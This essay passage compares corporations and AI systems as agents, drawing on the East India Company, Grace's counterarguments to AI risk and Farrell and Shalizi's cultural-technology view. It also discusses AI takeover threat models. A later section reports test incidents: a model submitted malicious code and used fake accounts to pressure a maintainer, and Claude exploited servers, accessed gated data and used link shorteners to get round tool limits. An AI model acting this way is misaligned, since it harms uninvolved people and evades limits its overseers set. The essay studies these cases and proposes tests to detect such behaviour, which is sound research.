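Each councillor is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. One remedy is to vote on only the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third from the results. The council then closes the tannery, although two of its three members oppose closing it.

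With a third premise, the council can overrule all of its members. Suppose the councillors agree that they should close the tannery only if the waste is harmful, no filter would fix it, and the town can bear the loss of jobs. Each of the three councillors rejects a different premise, so all three oppose closure. But when they vote on each premise separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the council closes the tannery.

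List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule can't remove the problem in general. No rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, count all members equally, decide every proposition by the same method using only the votes on that proposition, and always give complete and consistent answers. To be consistent, an organisation must therefore sometimes depart from its members' views on a particular question.

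The council's own judgements explain what it does, even though they come entirely from its members. Someone who asked each councillor about closure would predict the wrong result, because the result depends on the procedure the council follows. This is true even if, as a sceptic could say, "the council decided" is only shorthand for three people following that procedure.

### A company with an army

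The English East India Company is an extreme case of a corporation pursuing its own ends. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it build forts, raise troops and make war. In 1757 its forces defeated the nawab of Bengal at Plassey, after one of his commanders agreed to betray him. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which had perhaps 20 million people. The company kept collecting them after the harvests failed in 1769, and millions died in the famine that followed, though historians dispute how many.

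The East India Company adapted when it met obstacles. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that it had been paying bribes to protect its monopoly. Later, China banned opium, which the company relied on to help pay for Chinese tea. The company kept the drug off its own ships, auctioned it in Calcutta and left private merchants to smuggle it into China. This looks like agency by Kenton and colleagues' test, because the company changed its method when keeping the old one would have meant losing the tea trade.

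The East India Company was not a very unified agent. Its directors in London often opposed conquest because wars were expensive. A letter to Calcutta took about six months and the reply took as long, so governors could fight a war and explain it to London afterwards. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, greatly enlarged the company's territory and its debts, and London did not replace him until 1805. The company came to rule much of India, although many of its directors would have preferred trade to conquest.

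Parliament got its chance to intervene when the company ran short of money in 1772. The government lent it £1.4 million, and the Regulating Act of 1773 limited its dividends and made it show ministers its correspondence from India. A much tougher bill in 1783 would have handed control to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against it, and the bill failed in the House of Lords after the king made his opposition known. A milder act in 1784 put a government board over the company's political and military affairs.

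Parliament opened most trade with India to competitors in 1813 and made the East India Company stop trading altogether in 1833. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over its territories. Parliament dissolved what was left of the company in 1874.

Parliament took 85 years after its first serious attempt to remove the East India Company from government, and another 16 to abolish it. It succeeded partly because it renewed the company's rights for only a fixed period, usually 20 years, so the company had to keep seeking renewal. The company also needed British money and the protection of the Royal Navy. But Parliament regained control for itself, not for the people of Bengal, who could vote out neither the company nor the Crown that replaced it.

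### An argument that may prove too much

People have often noticed the resemblance between corporations and the AI of science fiction. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, an essay from 2013, suggests that firms pursuing profit made life better for a long time, then became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. The essay treats this as a reason to worry about corporations. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used the same resemblance to question the case for an AI catastrophe. That case, as she sets it out, has three steps:

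1. AI systems more capable than any person will probably pursue goals, because such systems are useful.
2. Their goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to give a machine everything people value, and a bad goal such as maximising revenue can be profitable for a while.
3. Capable systems with bad goals would take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gathering resources.

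Grace then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument. Companies do better when they pursue goals, no one has written a corporate charter that captures everything people value, and a large company can do far more than any one person. By the same reasoning, corporations should have destroyed civilisation or be on the way to ruling it. They do cause serious problems, but few people think those problems threaten human survival.

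She still thinks an existential catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern, though she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She wants proponents of the argument to specify which difference between AI and corporations makes AI more dangerous. She mentions some possibilities herself: corporations are made of people who can restrain them, and they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over.

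One real difference is that corporations have relied on people to carry out their decisions. The East India Company, for example, needed clerks and soldiers to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end this kind of reliance on people.

Corporations are also slow and divided. A firm that doubles its staff does not double what it can do, because new employees need training and managers, and have their own careers to consider. But a thousand copies of an AI model start with the same training and can share information in seconds.

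Copies of a model might not cooperate against people, though. Anyone plotting against those in power has to do it in secret and trust the other plotters, which is one reason so many military coups fail. Greater power also doesn't automatically let one party take over. A soldier with modern weapons could have defeated a large group of ancient soldiers, but no single soldier can conquer a country today, because everyone else has better weapons too. AI might likewise be unable to take over if people's tools for checking it improved as quickly as it did. That is a lot to assume, because developers already have so much trouble telling good behaviour from behaviour meant for a test.

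Corporations have also been tolerable because governments are stronger than they are. A company has to answer to courts and tax offices, and no government would let Amazon keep nuclear missiles. The East India Company did its worst damage in Bengal, where for years no stronger body restrained it. So the history of corporations is mainly evidence that people can live with powerful agents that are supervised by even more powerful ones.

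Governments are a better comparison for an AI that nothing could overrule, and their record is much worse. They have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and have come close to using them by mistake. In the twentieth century they killed tens of millions of their own subjects, not always intentionally. In a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops that peasants needed, and more than 30 million people starved.

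No government has ever ruled the whole world, and even the most powerful rulers die. Stalin's successors released most of the prisoners in his labour camps within a few years of his death. An AI system would not die of old age. It might have rivals of similar strength, depending on how many such systems people built and how far ahead the best one was.

Grace's objection that systems can pursue goals to very different degrees seems stronger to me than her comparison with corporations. A thermostat barely pursues a goal. A smarter one might also open the windows, and an extreme one would do anything that helped keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, even build a mining empire. Many useful machines could pursue goals only weakly. A robot might tidy a house by following thousands of fixed rules, without ever looking for strange new methods. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow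 the rules to those who advance the company's interests in surprising ways, and they may want the same from AI.

Seizing power also takes a lot of effort, so an agent may not try even if power would help it reach its goals. Grace says she would like some good romance, and that ruling the universe might help, but she spends very little time trying to take it over. An AI told to increase Amazon's market share might likewise find that selling people more things works better than attacking them.

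Her argument is weakest for difficult tasks. If nobody knows how to do something, a system that can reliably do it has to find new methods, and some of those may involve other people's money or computers. Companies now sell AI agents for such tasks.

### Libraries, markets and characters

Farrell and Shalizi think that arguments about what AI wants start from a mistake. They compared language models to markets and bureaucracies in their 2023 essay. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they developed the idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), which added writing and libraries to the comparison because all of these let people use what other people know. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

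Farrell and colleagues argued that people take chatbots for agents, and treat markets and states as characters, because stories about characters are easier to follow than huge impersonal systems. In their view, a real agent can perceive a changing world and act on it, revise its beliefs when the evidence changes, and come up with new goals. They held that large models only sample and generate text or images, and that making them bigger would not turn them into agents. They allowed that some future AI system might be an agent, since human brains show that agency is possible.

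In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They see no real intentions in today's AI or in the markets and bureaucracies that preceded it. They also deny that language models are optimisers, because training a model to reduce its errors doesn't mean the finished model is trying to minimise or maximise anything. They cite research by Hägele and others which found that models tend to become "hot messes" the longer they reason. A system that becomes confused in this way is unlikely to be the relentless planner that Aguirre fears.

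A model stored on a disk pursues no goals, and a model that writes one answer and stops has little opportunity to pursue any. But an AI agent is a model inside a loop. Software carries out the action the model proposes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action, perhaps hundreds of times. Together, the model and the software perceive, act and revise their approach. Farrell and colleagues compared language models to library card catalogues, which was reasonable for most of what people did with chatbots in early 2025. The comparison fits agents less well, because an agent can try another method when its first one fails.

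List and Pettit's work also counts against part of the argument, because if a company can have aims without having feelings, an AI system's lack of feelings doesn't show that it has no aims. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that companies have no aims either, and that only the people in them do. They would then need another way to explain why the East India Company's opium trade consistently served the company through several generations of staff.

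### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left the internet connected and switched off some safety filters to see what the models were capable of. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and attributed 17 of the actions to one model.

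The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real harm.

The test conditions affect what the agents' behavior shows about their goals. The agents had been given a hacking task, and nobody had told them to stay off the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers didn't yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it did believe that, it may not have intended any real harm, just as an actor who shoots someone with what he thinks is a prop gun has made a terrible mistake but hasn't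 tried to kill anyone.

The institute's later experiments make that excuse less convincing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies behaved similarly, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

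In September, Anthropic described other incidents in which it had found much the same pattern. Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task". In one case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software.

Some of the conduct occurred when Claude had not been asked to hack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases, some on US government agency websites. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and accessed data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for opening web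 pages. Anthropic, which is judging its own product, considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents and says they had minimal effect.

Claude's use of link shorteners did the least harm of these examples, but it is the clearest case of adapting to an obstacle. When its tool wouldn't open a page, Claude used link shorteners to get around the limit. The East India Company's opium auctions followed the same pattern, on a far larger scale and with far worse results. In both cases, somebody had set a limit, and the system found another way to pursue the same goal.

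In these accounts, the models' goals came from their assigned work rather than from a secret plan, though no one had asked for the methods they used.

### When the task is over

Whether such a system has inner motives makes no difference to the person it targets. If fake accounts pressure a programmer to accept bad code, the programmer has the same problem whether the model behind them wants something or is continuing a pattern it learned from stories about hackers. If agency means goal-directed behaviour that adapts to obstacles, which is all that Kenton and colleagues' test requires, then today's AI agents have some agency, at least for the length of a task.

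Motives matter more for predicting what a system will do next. If Mythos 5 attacked the project only because attacking seemed like a way to complete its assignment, then clearer limits and better training to respect them should prevent most such attacks, and an attack should stop when the assignment ends. But if training has given a model a lasting aim, such as earning high scores, that aim could affect how it does bookkeeping as well as hacking, and the model might pursue it against instructions.

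Researchers could test whether an AI agent has an aim that outlasts its task by telling it, halfway through a run, that someone else had found the data and nothing more it did would count. An agent pursuing only the task should stop and give up any access it had gained. If the agent often kept stolen passwords for later, it would be pursuing something besides the task.

They could also block an agent's usual route and count how often it still succeeds. Suppose it finds the data in 60 of 100 runs, mostly by the same route. If blocking that route cuts its successes to 5, it was probably following a routine. If it still succeeds 55 times by various other routes, it is steering towards the result, whatever is going on inside it. The same experiment would help to test the idea that models are hot messes, because a confused system should fail in scattered ways rather than reach the same result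 by different routes.

A third experiment would give a model many unrelated jobs, such as translating a letter or checking invoices, each with a chance to obtain extra computing time that the job didn't need. Taking the extra time once could be an accident, but taking it in job after job would suggest that the model had an aim that persisted across jobs.

Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since the model's stated reasons may be false. Good behaviour has to be interpreted more cautiously, because an agent might give up passwords it has stolen because it thinks someone is watching. Researchers would therefore also have to look at what agents do in ordinary use when customers cancel their work.

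Organisations often carry on after their task is over. In 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity later called the March of Dimes to fight polio. It paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into use in 1955 and soon made polio rare in the United States. The charity still had staff, thousands of volunteers and an excellent way of raising money, so in 1958 it took up birth defects instead of closing. The people who ran it chose this openly, and it was probably good for children. If an AI agent found itself new work after its users had cancelled its old task, that would be strong evidence that Farrell and Shalizi are wrong.
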